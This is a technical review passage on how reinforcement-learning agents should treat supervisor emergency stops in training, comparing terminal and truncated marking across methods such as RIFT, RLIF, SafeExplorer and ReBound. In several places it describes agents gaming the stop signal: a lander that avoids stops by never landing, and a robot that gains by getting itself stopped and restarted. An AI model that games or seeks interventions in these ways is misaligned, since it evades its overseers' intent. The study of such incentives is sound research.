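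Stored data makes the problem worse. Suppose half the records of the fast action come from each supervisor. Under terminal marking, the critic settles on a value of about 77, which is wrong under either supervisor. If only the lenient supervisor then remains, the agent keeps choosing the slow action until the strict supervisor's share of those records falls below about 11%. That can take a long time, because an agent that avoids the fast action adds few new records of it, and the lander's replay buffer held up to a million transitions.

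Stale records are a particular problem when the stops come from people. Pronovost and colleagues consider the reuse of old intervention data a major practical benefit, since human supervision is expensive to collect. Terminal flags reduce that benefit, because the learner still treats every stored stop as a true ending after the environment has changed.

With truncation, the critic still depends partly on the supervisor. A strict supervisor imposes the penalty more often, which is why the truncated values in the table differ by 0.9. With a penalty of more than 20 per stop, the truncated agent would also prefer the slow action under the strict supervisor and the fast action under the lenient one. But the designer chose that penalty and can lower it. Pronovost and colleagues note that if a supervisor misses a share p of the stops that were due, the only effect in their method is to multiply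 the average penalty by 1 − p. Under terminal marking, missed stops would also change the transition probabilities.

### When the stops continue after training

The argument for fixed dynamics is strongest if the finished policy will run without the supervisor. Pronovost and colleagues measured success by testing each policy in the original environment with no stops, and used separate tests to measure how often the supervisor would have intervened. A critic that included the supervisor in its dynamics would have prepared the lander for stops that didn't occur in the success tests.

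However, many machines keep their monitors after training. Suppose a warehouse robot has a scanner that cuts the motor power whenever a person comes too close, and each cut means a failed delivery. The altered probabilities T′ are then the real ones, and a truncated target would include rewards from deliveries the robot will never complete. Under the rule of Pardo and colleagues, this stop is part of the environment, so terminal marking is correct.

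The rule then also requires that the agent can observe what determines the ending. In a match this is the clock, and for a stop it would be whatever affects φ, such as the scanner's range or who is on duty. The agent with two supervisors learns the average value of 77 if it can't observe which one is on duty. If it could, and shifts were much longer than its horizon, it would go slowly under the strict supervisor and fast under the lenient one. That policy earns the most reward, but few safety system designers would want it.

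Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, mark a step as terminal if it would end a run in deployment. They trained robots to drive to a goal among obstacles, with a penalty of 10 for each collision. Any collision in their tests ended the trial as a failure, so they marked every collision as terminal. During training, the robot could still continue in the same scene until it reached a fixed number of collisions. If the first step after a collision was free of contact, they left it out of the training data, because a robot in a real trial would never take that step.

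With two collisions allowed per episode, the success rate rose from 93% to 96% in the training environment and from 74% to 80% in an unfamiliar one, averaged over ten seeds. Collisions were terminal in both versions, so these figures measure the benefit of fewer resets and don't compare the markings. The design does show that ending the target and ending the data collection are separate decisions. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* separates them too. When the agent breaks a constraint, the simulator continues, but the discount on future reward shrinks by a factor between 0 and 1, which plays the part of 1 − φ. All four combinations are in use:

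| | Future reward no longer counts, or counts less | Future reward still counts |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection ends | Crash of the lander | Training time limit; truncated stop |
| Data collection continues | Wang and colleagues' collisions; broken constraints with a smaller discount | Ordinary step; collision followed by recovery |

The last combination matters for stops because a stopped machine often resumes its task after a delay, once a person frees the robot or restarts the software. The correct target uses the value of the state after the restart, discounted for the lost time, so neither simple marking is accurate. In the simulated racing experiment, recovery took 38 steps on average, and at γ = 0.99 that delay preserves about 68% of the later value.

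Such a delay can change which action is best in the task with the fast and slow actions. If a stop triggers 1% of the time, carries a penalty of 1, and leads to a restart in a normal state after some steps without reward, the fast action remains better for delays of up to 21 steps. At 38 steps, the fast action's value falls to about 90, below the slow action's 100. The length of the delay makes no difference to the choice under plain truncation, which always favours the fast action, or under terminal marking, which always favours the slow one.

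The correct marking therefore depends on the process in which the policy is meant to do well. Someone has to decide which process that is, because the stopped transition doesn't show it. The same record could come from a lander that will later fly unsupervised, a robot whose delivery has failed, or a car that will be driving again in two seconds.

That decision determines the correct target, but training on this target may not give the best policy. The test drives in *ReBound* ended at the first collision, as the terminal target assumes, yet the full ReBound method, whose critic counted driving after recovery, did better than the terminal version. On the smallest simulated track, its average return was 139.7, compared with 52.9 for the terminal version, and it collided in 3% of test drives, compared with 70%. The researchers attribute this to the critic learning a target more easily when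 it has no sudden drop at the wall. The full method also subtracted the average reward at each step, and without that adjustment it had lower returns than the terminal version on all three tracks.

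## What happened when emergency stops were marked as terminal?

In an appendix to their paper, Pronovost and colleagues describe training runs in which the lander received no penalty for stops, or any other new reward, and still learned to avoid them. The supervisor affected the critic's targets only through the terminal flag. The lander started from a prior policy and should have kept it, but its success rate collapsed. The wider problem that motivated the method in these runs is that a policy can avoid every stop without doing the task.

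### Many policies avoid stops

The lander that stays away from the ground is one case of this problem, which Pronovost and colleagues describe geometrically. They represent a policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. If policies may choose actions at random, the visit patterns that the task's dynamics allow form a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces. A policy's stop rate is the average of φ(s,a) over its pattern, so it is a linear function on this shape. Its minimum lies at a corner, along an edge or across a whole face, and all the policies there trigger equally few stops.

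The size of that face depends on the supervisor. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best policy, the face shrinks to one point, and the lander must follow the best policy to avoid stops. Almost any policy avoids stops if the supervisor stops only one action in one state. Pronovost and colleagues call this property the informativeness of the supervisor's strategy and measure it by the largest difference in task reward between two policies on the face. They also prove that no rule for choosing a policy from the face works for every task, because whenever the face contains at least two patterns, some reward function makes the chosen one worse than another.

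### Learning from the stop signal alone

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the timing of interventions to train a policy. The method, Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback, gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a person intervenes and 0 to every other step, then trains the policy on these rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake late, but one trained to avoid interventions can learn to stay out of such situations.

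In RLIF the person may take over for a few steps, several times in one episode, so the code has no ending to mark.

The method depends on people intervening at the right moments, and in simulation this mattered more than how well the expert acted afterward. Luo and colleagues compared two simulated supervisors. One usually intervened when a reference value function rated the expert's action clearly above the agent's, and the other intervened at random. In a task where a robotic hand rotates a pen, the average success rate was 78% with the first supervisor and 35% with the second. In another test, with a simulated two-legged walker, the expert could reach only about 20% of the reference score. The walker scored 103 out of a nominal 100 when a good value function decided when to intervene, but 34 when the value function came from a very weak expert's data.

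A robot arm supervised by a human operator learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded in all 20 test trials after about 20 minutes of training. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a success rate of 95%. The operator watched the whole task and intervened whenever the robot did poorly, so these interventions were probably a much more informative signal than a rule about descent speed.

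The theory behind RLIF makes a similar assumption. Luo and colleagues consider two policies, the expert's own and the reference policy used to decide when to intervene. They prove that the learned policy falls short of the best possible policy by no more than the better of these two does, plus a margin for mistakes that the supervisor tolerates. For the proof, they replace the reward of −1 for each intervention with a reward of 1 for each step without one. They call the change harmless because the two rewards differ by a constant. It is harmless in the never-ending task they analyse, but not when landing ends the episode.

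### Staying close to a prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues use the prior policy to choose among the policies that avoid stops. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), maximizes the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ −φ(sₜ,aₜ) − w·KL(π, π₀) ]

where π is the new policy and π₀ the prior. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's action probabilities in a state are from the prior's. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The weight w sets the price of departing from the prior.

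When w is small, the best policy is close to the one that most resembles the prior among those stopped least often. Pronovost and colleagues prove that this policy never has a higher stop rate than the prior. RLIF has no such guarantee, because its algorithm also rewards randomness, and too large a reward for it can raise the stop rate. If some policy avoids all stops, RIFT in effect uses log π₀(a|s) as the task reward among such policies, while RLIF uses zero. RIFT therefore needs a prior that contains some information about the task. A prior trained only on the stop signal succeeded in nearly half its flights, and RIFT barely changed that rate.

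The comparison of the two methods used three simulated tasks from Gymnasium: the lander, a running robot called Half Cheetah and a two-legged walker. A policy trained on the true reward acted as the supervisor and applied the threshold rule described earlier. The priors imitated this policy with varying success. A lander flight counted as successful if it scored at least 200 points.

RIFT did better than RLIF across these tasks. Its advantage was largest when the supervisor was lenient and the prior was good. On the lander, the researchers also delayed each stop by a fixed number of steps:

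| Delay in steps | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

RLIF's results varied widely between runs, with a margin of 16 points either way even without a delay. RIFT also tolerated most of the random errors the researchers added to the stops.

This comparison used a simpler version of RLIF than the original. It was RIFT with w set to zero, and the supervisor only pressed the stop. In the original, Luo and colleagues also let the algorithm learn from the expert's actions after a takeover, and they started it with a small set of recorded attempts. The 62% is therefore a result for learning from stops alone, not for the full method.

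The policies also looked different. RLIF's Half Cheetah bounced up and down and moved forward slowly, while RIFT's ran faster. Under the rule on descent speed and height, RLIF's lander stayed away from the ground, while RIFT's landed. When the rule concerned only horizontal motion, RIFT's lander still crashed in some flights because the rule did not cover crashes. In another test, when the researchers extended the forbidden region to include descents that the expert itself made, RIFT's lander approached more slowly than the expert or the prior and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

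RIFT records stops as truncations, so these results show that the method can work well with that marking, but not how well it would have worked if stops had been marked as terminal.

### Why residual Q-learning needs fixed dynamics

RIFT adjusts the prior with residual Q-learning, a method from *Residual Q-Learning* by Li, Tang and colleagues that adds a new requirement to an existing policy when the reward behind that policy is unknown. In one of their tests, a car had learned to park by imitation, and the added reward was meant to keep it off the boundaries of the parking space. The share of attempts that respected the boundaries rose from 11% to 66%, and the parking success rate rose from 71% to 84%.

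The derivation assumes that the prior is a maximum-entropy policy, one that earns a bonus for randomness along with its reward. A temperature α sets the size of the bonus. Such a policy chooses actions with probability

π₀(a|s) = exp[(Q₀(s,a) − V₀(s)) / α],

where V₀(s) = α log Σ exp(Q₀(s,a)/α), summed over the actions. Solving for the value of an action gives

Q₀(s,a) = α log π₀(a|s) + V₀(s).

The policy therefore shows how the actions in a state compare, but not how good the state is, because adding 50 to the value of every action would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

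Let r₀ be the unknown old reward and r_R the residual reward, which RIFT sets to −1 on a stopped step and 0 otherwise. The new problem has the reward ωr₀ + r_R, where ω sets the importance of the old task. If nothing else changes, the values in the two problems are:

- old: Q₀ = r₀ + γE[V₀(s′)]
- new: Q₁ = ωr₀ + r_R + γE[V₁(s′)]

Residual Q-learning trains its critic on the difference Q_R = Q₁ − ωQ₀. Multiplying the first line by ω and subtracting it from the second removes the unknown reward:

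Q_R = r_R + γE[V₁(s′) − ωV₀(s′)].

Two unknown values remain. But Q₁ equals Q_R + ωQ₀, and Q₀ contains V₀ as a separate term, so V₁(s′) is the sum of ωV₀(s′) and a quantity that the code can compute:

V_R(s′) = α log Σ exp[(Q_R(s′,a′) + w log π₀(a′|s′)) / α], with w = ωα.

The two copies of ωV₀(s′) cancel, which leaves Q_R = r_R + γE[V_R(s′)]. The critic can learn Q_R from the residual reward and the prior's probabilities alone.

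The cancellation works because both problems continue to the same next states with the same probabilities. Suppose instead that only the new problem ends at a stop. As before, take the stop to be independent of the next state, given s and a. The factor 1 − φ then applies to V₁ but not to V₀, and the subtraction gives

Q_R = r_R + γ(1 − φ)E[V_R(s′)] − ωγφE[V₀(s′)].

The last term is the value from the old task that the stopped agent loses, and it can't be computed from the prior. With ω = 1, γ = 0.99 and an old value of 50 for the next state, if a stop is certain, the target should be −1 − 49.5, or −50.5. Code that only marks the stop as terminal uses −1. The residual critic then solves neither the original task with a penalty for stops nor the original task with stops that end it.

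The two problems only need to have the same dynamics. If the prior had been optimal in a task that already ended at the same stops, the factor 1 − φ would appear in both lines, the unknown term would cancel again, and marking the stops as terminal would be consistent. It is inconsistent for a lander whose prior imitates uninterrupted flights.

The unknown term also depends on which old reward one assumes. Many rewards produce the same prior, and with fixed dynamics they all lead to the same new policy. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to r₀ at every step raises V₀ by 100 but leaves the prior unchanged. If stops are terminal only in the new problem, that constant increases the loss from each stop by 99. Choosing r₀ = α log π₀ makes V₀ zero in every state, so the unknown term disappears. When stops are marked as terminal, the code in effect solves the problem for this reward.

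### Terminal flags with zero reward

Besides the theoretical objection that terminal marking changes the dynamics, the appendix gives a practical one based on the lander runs with zero reward.

Pronovost and colleagues applied residual fine-tuning to the lander, marked every stop as terminal, and set the residual reward to zero on every step, including stopped ones. The new reward then differed from the old one only by the factor ω, so the policy should have converged to the prior. Instead, the stop rate fell and the success rate collapsed. The researchers conclude that "early termination by itself is enough" to make a policy avoid stops above all else.

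They attribute the result to reward dominance, meaning that the future reward lost through termination outweighs every other term in the objective. The policy can't collect any more reward once the episode ends, so it gives up the prior to keep the episode going. To fix this, they record each stop as a truncation, which keeps the value of the next state in the target.

The policy's stop rate fell in these runs even though no reward discouraged stops. A designer therefore can't assume that a terminal flag is neutral just because the penalty is zero. The reason for the fall is harder to establish.

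### Checking the explanation against the equations

Terminal marking discourages stops only when the value it removes is positive, as the earlier comparison of targets showed. With zero residual reward, that value comes only from the objective's two remaining terms, the prior's log-probabilities and the bonus for randomness. Pronovost and colleagues don't work out the sign of that value. The calculation below uses their equations to find it, but is not part of their paper.

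Their proof that RIFT solves the intended problem sets the temperature α equal to the prior's weight w. Suppose that Q_R is 0 everywhere. The value of the next state is then

V_R(s′) = α log Σ π₀(a′|s′) = α log 1 = 0,

because the prior's probabilities add up to 1. A truncated stop has the target 0 + γ × 0, and a terminal stop has the target 0. Both equal the assumed value, so Q_R = 0 solves the equations under either marking, and with a discount factor below 1 there is no other solution. The resulting policy is exactly the prior. The exact equations therefore predict that nothing happens in the zero-reward runs, even with terminal flags.

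They also rule out reward dominance before training reaches that solution. If the policy differs from the prior, each step contributes an average of −α·KL(π, π₀), which is never positive. Ending the episode would avoid this penalty on later steps, so terminal marking would push the policy slightly toward stops, the opposite of what the researchers saw.

The paper's explanation would fit the original task if emergency stops ended it, because the agent would then lose V₀(s′), which could be large. But the residual critic never receives the original reward or its value, so that loss can't affect the policy through the critic's targets. Something in the practical algorithm must have made the rest of the flight look valuable.

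The temperature is one possible explanation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, show that penalizing distance from the prior amounts to adding the old and new rewards only under certain conditions, including that the prior and the new policy have the same temperature. They add that the prior's temperature may be unknown and that the new policy need not keep it. Li and colleagues let their software adjust the temperature during training, and Pronovost and colleagues did the same for the lander while holding w at 0.001, so the equality in the proof may not hold in the experiments.

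Another candidate is the way the code represents the prior. The lander's engine commands are continuous numbers between −1 and 1, so π₀ is a probability density, which can exceed 1 and have a positive logarithm. Pronovost and colleagues replaced the prior's distribution with a bell curve centered on its preferred action, with standard deviation 0.05. The logarithm of this curve is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance from the preferred action. At w = 0.001 and with two engine commands, the constant adds about 0.004 to every step. Including it changes the value that a terminal stop removes, though it would make no difference in a task without endings.

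The table gives the value of flying on forever when the residual reward is zero, γ is 0.99 and the preferred commands are in the middle of their range:

| Temperature α | Value with the constant | Value without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | +0.17 | −0.24 |
| 0.001 (equal to w) | 0 | −0.42 |
| 0.002 | −0.28 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | +4.0 | +3.6 |

The sign depends on both settings. A temperature far above w makes continued flight valuable in either column, because the bonus for randomness outweighs the prior's term. A temperature below w makes it valuable only if the code keeps the constant. Between those ranges, terminal marking would make stops attractive.

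Small as these values are, the value of the remaining flight can overwhelm the prior because the temperatures are small too. The new policy multiplies the prior's probabilities by exp(Q_R/α), where α is the temperature, and then rescales them. At a temperature of 0.001, an action whose Q_R is 0.005 lower than the others' becomes about 150 times less likely relative to them.

For the same reason, an ordinary error in the critic might be enough to create a preference for avoiding stops, even though no term in the objective supports one. Suppose the critic overrates every state by 0.005. With truncation, the error raises the targets for stopped and unstopped steps equally, but with terminal marking, the stopped step's target stays at zero while the others rise, so the critic learns to value stopped steps less.

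These causes are conjectures, since Pronovost and colleagues don't report the temperature or the critic's values during the zero-reward runs. A high temperature early in training, before the automatic adjustment lowered it, would be consistent with the fall in stops. It would also weaken the prior's influence on the policy. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy's engine commands would spread ten times as widely as the prior's. That spread alone wouldn't harm the test flights, which always used the policy's central action, but it could move the policy away from the prior during training.

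A positive value for continued flight would also explain why the success rate collapsed along with the stop rate. Landing also ends the episode, and its last step is terminal regardless of how emergency stops are marked. If the lander gains from every further step, it has an incentive to stay off the ground even where no supervisor would stop it.

One of the researchers' checks makes this account less certain. They kept the policy fixed for the first 200,000 of 2.5 million training steps so that the critic could settle. They chose that period by running residual Q-learning with zero residual reward until they found settings that kept performance stable. Landings would have been terminal in those runs too, so a strong incentive to stay in the air should have shown up. Either the incentive was weaker in those runs, or the terminal stops had some further effect, such as the contrast with an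 error in the critic.

The practical algorithm can also fail without any stops. When the researchers trained Half Cheetah with zero residual reward and the prior's original distribution, performance collapsed, even though they had kept the policy fixed for the first million steps. They suspect that the policy moved toward extreme actions, where that distribution assigns high log-probabilities. Switching to the bell curve kept the policy close to the prior. They report using the bell curve in all their experiments, so this fault is unlikely to explain the lander's collapse. Li and colleagues found a related problem. They show that their method is equivalent in theory to ordinary maximum-entropy learning with the prior's log-probability added to the reward, but when they trained the parking car that way, the algorithm failed to find a solution.

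The zero-reward test covers one task, and Pronovost and colleagues present its results as training curves. They don't compare it with a matching run that used truncated stops and zero reward, which would separate the effect of the flag from other faults in the algorithm. They also don't give a table of success rates under the two markings with the usual penalty of −1, so we don't know how much of RIFT's 99% success rate on the lander depends on truncation. All the supervisors were programs. A human supervisor who grows more lenient as the lander improves, or reacts to something outside its eight state variables, could change the result under either marking.

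## Where does the value after a stop come from if nobody sees what follows?

The target for a truncated stop contains V(s′), the critic's estimate of the value of the state the agent just reached. One-step training corrects that estimate only with transitions that start from s′. After an ordinary step, the next row of the record is such a transition, but after a stop there is no next row, so nothing in the stopped episode can correct the estimate.

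### A table entry that never changes

Suppose the critic is a table with a separate value for each state, and entering s′ always triggers a stop. The agent never acts in s′, so V(s′) keeps its initial value. With an initial value of 10, a penalty of 1, and γ = 0.99, the target for the stopped step is −1 + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9.

A task with two actions shows how this affects the policy. In state s, the agent can wait, which gives no reward and leaves it in s, or enter s′, which triggers a stop. No reward is positive, so no policy can have a true value above 0. But the critic's estimates settle at 8.9 for entering and 0.99 × 8.9, or about 8.8, for waiting. Waiting has a positive estimate only because the agent can still enter s′ later. The agent therefore goes straight to s′, where the supervisor stops it. More training doesn't help, because each new stop produces the same target of 8.9.

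The designer could raise the penalty above 9.9 or start the table at 0. With V(s′) = 0, the truncated and terminal targets are both −1, so the marking makes no difference for this step. Either way, the target can be badly wrong. It should be 48.5 if the true continuation value is 50, and −100 if the agent is about to crash and receive a reward of −100.

Designers often choose high initial values to encourage exploration. The agent tries each option, and poor results lower that option's value. A stop prevents those results from reaching the critic.

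### Data from other episodes

The problem gradually goes away if the supervisor sometimes misses a stop. Suppose this happens on one entry in ten, the agent earns nothing after s′, and each update moves a value in the table a tenth of the way toward its target. After 23 missed stops, V(s′) falls from 10 to about 0.9, and the average target for entering becomes negative. This takes about 230 entries, and on 23 of them the agent continues from a state the supervisor wanted it to avoid.

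The agent may also reach s′ by another route, since a supervisor might stop one manoeuvre but allow another that leads to the same speed and height. Expert recordings can help if the learning method can use actions that someone else chose. A person or program may also steer the machine out of trouble while the code records the steps.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* notes that partial-episode bootstrapping, like bootstrapping in general, needs "reliable predictions". It recommends enough exploration, and varied starting states if short episodes would otherwise keep the agent from seeing the whole task. A time limit rarely makes predictions unreliable by itself. A hopping robot that runs out of time at step 300 is in the middle of a hop much like its earlier ones. Safety stops tend to cut episodes short in the same dangerous states, and they prevent the exploration the paper recommends.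 Varied starts would help only if some episodes began in those states and the supervisor let them continue, which is easier to allow in a simulator than on a real machine.

### What a neural network fills in

A neural network computes V(s′) with the same weights it uses for every other state, so training on similar states changes the estimate. This can work well for the lander, because the eight numbers describing its state one step past a limit on descent speed differ little from those in the data. But the network may extend a trend too far. If faster descents have higher values right up to the limit because they reach the pad sooner, the network may predict still higher values beyond it, where the craft would crash.

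Soft actor-critic, which Pronovost and colleagues used in their lander experiments, adds a second extrapolation. It calculates V(s′) from the actions the current policy would choose at s′, and the policy hasn't trained on that state either.

The RIFT method still landed successfully when a rule stopped every entry to a region of high descent speeds. Extrapolation was evidently good enough there, but the setting made this easy. In the exact equations behind RIFT, no state has a residual value above 0, and a state from which the lander can easily recover has a value close to 0. A network that outputs roughly 0 for unfamiliar states therefore gives a reasonable target of about −1. In a task with rewards in the hundreds, a modest relative error in V(s′) could outweigh a penalty of −1.

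The other lander tests were even further from the worst case. In the main tests, the supervisor judged the value of each action, so a stop could leave the lander in a state it also reached through acceptable actions. When the researchers delayed the stops, the data included up to 64 steps after the behaviour that triggered them.

### Missed stops and false stops

Pronovost and colleagues also added random errors to the supervisor's decisions on the lander. For missed stops, the error rate was the chance of missing a stop on each step that called for one. For false stops, it was the chance that a flight of typical successful length would include at least one. RIFT's success rates were:

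| Error rate | With missed stops | With false stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 40% | 99% | 97% |
| 80% | 99% | 92% |
| 90% | 99% | 91% |
| 95% | 97% | 85% |
| 98% | 98% | 78% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |

Missed stops did little harm. When the supervisor missed 99% of the stops it should have made, the average penalty for a step that deserved one fell from 1 to 0.01, but this was still larger than the penalty for departing from the prior, which was 0.001 per unit of divergence. Persistent bad behaviour also had about a 40% chance of triggering at least one stop over 50 such steps. When the supervisor missed a stop, the flight continued, so the critic received some of the data that truncation normally lacks.

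False stops removed data instead. At the 99% setting, if no genuine stops occur, about 32 flights in 100 get past the first quarter of their normal length, 10 get past the halfway point and only 1 reaches the end. The state after a false stop is usually an ordinary one that other flights continue from, so V(s′) can be accurate early in the flight. But the training data includes very few landings, and bootstrapping can't replace them.

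Pronovost and colleagues attribute the drop in success to this loss of data. The −1 reward for each false stop may also have contributed, since on average it acts as a small penalty on every step in the air. If a successful flight takes 250 steps, the 99% setting means a false stop on about 1.8% of steps, and a lander that hovers forever accumulates about 1.8 in discounted penalties. Landing or crashing ends these penalties. The experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the missing data.

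In the last row, RIFT's 61% (±17 points) is not significantly better than the 59% (±24 points) of RLIF, the method that learns from stops alone, although the researchers say RIFT remained significantly better even under extreme noise. A program generated all the stops, including the missed and false ones.

### Recording the recovery

One remedy is to let a second controller take over at the moment of intervention and record what it does. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated walking robots this way. When a robot's height or tilt strays too far from its normal standing posture, a recovery controller tries to bring it back. The robot earns no task reward during recovery.

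If recovery takes k steps and succeeds, the state where the controller took over has the value γᵏV(s″), where s″ is the first state back inside the safe region. For example, with γ = 0.99, returning after 20 steps to a state with value 100 gives a value of about 82. The agent resumes control in s″, so later data can correct the estimate of V(s″). If the robot falls on the last of the k steps, the value is the failure reward multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹. The formula is exact if the physics and the controller are deterministic. Otherwise, each recording provides one sample of the value.

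This is the value of being rescued, which can be much higher than the continuation value. A robot that would have fallen still receives 82 if the controller catches it. The figure is right if the controller stays in use after training, as Daneshmand and colleagues assume, but too high for a policy that will later run without it.

Over ten training runs per robot, the full method greatly reduced the average number of falls compared with PPO, with equal or better final rewards:

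| Robot | PPO | SafeExplorer |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 |
| Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot | 17,458 | 830 |

These counts exclude the falls that occurred while the recovery controllers were learning. If those falls are all added to the count for a single training run, the reductions are about 21-fold for HalfCheetah, 2-fold for Ant and 2.8-fold for Go1.

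The full method also excludes recovery steps from the policy update and trains the policy to imitate successful recoveries, so its overall results don't measure the benefit of the recorded values alone. In a five-run comparison, adding those values raised HalfCheetah's reward from 1,982 to 3,870, but the same version averaged only 2,608 in a separate batch of ten runs. For Ant and Go1, the reward during training hardly changed. When the researchers switched off the recovery controllers for testing, HalfCheetah's gain could no longer be distinguished from the variation between runs, while on Go1 the recorded values contributed more than any other component.

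Failed recoveries also help train the critic, because they identify states that lead to a fall. On Ant, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, and the method still worked. But with poor controllers on another simulated walker, the robot fell about three times as often as under PPO and failed to learn the task. If data collection ends mid-recovery, the code provisionally counts the recovery as a success and bootstraps, so a small part of the original problem remains.

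In Daneshmand and colleagues' experiments, an automatic rule triggered every recovery. They did not test human stops, and they leave emergency stops in driving to future work. If a stop only cuts the power, there is no recovery to record.

### Bootstrapping from the restart

A machine that resumes work after an interruption offers another way to avoid using V(s′). *ReBound* treats a collision and the recovery that follows as one long transition, with the target

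r + γᴸV(s_restart),

where L is 1 plus the number of recovery steps. The critic uses the value of the state in which the car starts driving again, and the next recorded steps can correct it.

The critic needs an accurate length for the interruption. To check this, the researchers changed the recovery times in recorded simulated drives, retrained small critics and measured how much of the value after recovery the critics kept in their estimates for the collision. For a 30-step recovery, the correct share is 74%, and the critics kept 80%. For 640 steps, the correct share is 0.2%, but they kept 31%, so they greatly overestimated the value of collisions with long recoveries. At the real car's 20 steps per second, 640 steps last 32 seconds, and a person may well need longer to reach a stopped robot and restart it.

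On a physical one-tenth-scale car, ReBound averaged a return of 68.3 over ten test drives that continued after collisions, compared with 3.9 for the version that treated collisions as terminal. The researchers trained each version only once. In simulation, the benefit depended on the learning algorithm. When they applied the same idea to soft actor-critic, returns rose on two tracks but fell from 256.5 to 186.8 on the third.

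The method could also cover a stop after which a person restarts the machine, but the value after the stop then depends on where the machine restarts. Suppose continuing is worth 60 to a robot, and a stop returns it after 38 steps to a starting position worth 100. With a penalty of 1, the target for the stop is about 66.6, which is more than 60, so the robot gains by getting itself stopped. The penalty would have to exceed about 7.6 to prevent this.

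In the ReBound experiments, an automatic controller handled every recovery during training. A person repositioned the car in one set of tests, but those drives ended at the first collision and didn't train the critic across a human reset. The method also assumes every collision is recoverable.

### Borrowing values from successful episodes

When nobody can continue the interrupted episodes in an existing dataset, similar episodes may provide the missing values. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, use recordings of robot arms that either completed a task or ran out of time. Treating each time-out as a failure makes the critic too pessimistic, an error they call truncation bias.

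The value scale runs from −1 at the goal to 1 for a state that never leads there, so lower values are better. A state k steps before success has the value 1 − 2γᵏ. The method calculates these values from successful episodes and applies them wherever a timed-out episode passes through a similar state. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a timed-out episode passes through a state that was 50 steps from success in another episode. That state receives about −0.2 instead of 1, and the state ten steps earlier in the timed-out episode receives about −0.1. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so the results depend on which images the neural network treats as similar.

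Wang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, moving a bowl and fitting a square nut onto a peg, and on cloth folding with a real robot arm that a person controlled remotely. Half the episodes in each dataset were time-outs. Of the methods compared, it was the best at predicting that a successful episode would reach its goal within the time it actually took. On cloth folding, its score was more than double the next best. It was somewhat worse at recognizing that a timed-out episode had little chance of success, because some failing states looked like promising ones. It also helped less on the nut task, where the policy couldn't recover after dropping the nut.

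Overestimating a state's value is a more serious fault after a safety stop than after a time-out. If the supervisor stops every episode that enters s′, no successful episode passes through it, and the network may assign it a value based on a similar-looking state just inside the safe limit. The study doesn't test this case. A person operated the arm in the cloth task, but unsuccessful episodes ended at a fixed limit of 300 steps. The method also evaluates only existing policies, so the study doesn't show what an agent would learn from the corrected values.

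### Continuing in simulation

A simulator can provide the steps missing after a stop without putting anyone at risk. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed a version of this in *Enter the Matrix* (2017). When a person presses the stop, the system redirects the agent's sensors and motor commands to a virtual world, where the agent continues to act and collect reward. Its experience then includes transitions that start from a virtual copy of s′. Riedl and Harrison demonstrated the idea in a simple grid world, not with people stopping a physical robot.

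In a simulated task such as the lander, the code could save the state at each stop and continue a copy of the flight without the supervisor. The return from that copy would give the critic a target for s′ and show how far off its earlier estimate was.

On a real machine, the virtual continuation is only as accurate as the simulator, and stops often occur where simulators are least reliable. ReBound used a physical car for training because tyre slip and other effects near the limit of grip are hard to model. Its comparison controller planned with a model that ignored slip, and it crashed at many corners on the larger simulated tracks. A critic that learned from such a model could overrate a fast turn that a supervisor had stopped for good reason. The simulator also needs to include whatever made the person intervene. If it leaves out ice that only the driver could see, the virtual car will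 continue on a dry road, and V(s′) will again be too high.

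## When should a stop count as a real end?

Terminal marking avoids the problem of the missing value because its target uses zero in place of V(s′). If the task's rewards are never negative, the true value of s′ is at least zero, so the critic may undervalue the future after a stop but can't overvalue it. The agent therefore can't be drawn toward a stop by an inflated estimate for an unseen state. Several methods mark stops as terminal on purpose, and the theory behind each of them assumes rewards that are never negative.

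### A smaller task to learn

Ainsworth and colleagues treat the emergency stop as a one-time change to the decision process. They choose a set of allowed states, such as those an expert passes through. Any step that leaves the set earns no reward and leads to the same absorbing state as a crash, while all other steps work as before. Because only the task changes, any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the new version.

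The agent then has fewer states to learn about. Truncation would keep the excluded states in the problem, because the target at the border would still depend on their values. In return, the agent may lose access to some good routes. Ainsworth and colleagues bound the total reward lost during training by the sum of two parts:

(number of episodes) × [J(π\*) − J(π̂\*)] + (learning loss in the smaller task)

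Here J is the expected reward per episode without stops, π\* is the best policy for the original task, and π̂\* is the best policy for the smaller one. The learning loss is the reward the agent misses while it is still learning. For one standard algorithm, the known bound on this loss has two terms, one growing with the square root of the number of states and the other with the square of that number. Halving the number of states cuts the first term by about 29% and the second by about 75%.

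The loss in each episode is also limited. If h(s) is the probability that the expert visits state s at least once in an episode of H steps, π̂\* falls short of the expert by at most H times the sum of h(s) over the excluded states. For example, if an episode has 100 steps and h(s) sums to 0.02 over the excluded states, the loss is at most 2 out of a highest possible return of 100.

If the expert never visits an excluded state and rewards are never negative, π̂\* is at least as good as the expert. The expert never triggers a stop, so it earns the same reward with or without the stops. In the smaller task, which includes the stops, π̂\* earns at least as much as the expert. Removing the stops can't reduce what π̂\* earns, because the extra steps never bring negative rewards. If rewards can be negative, this argument fails, and a policy that looked good because a stop prevented further losses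 could do badly without the supervisor.

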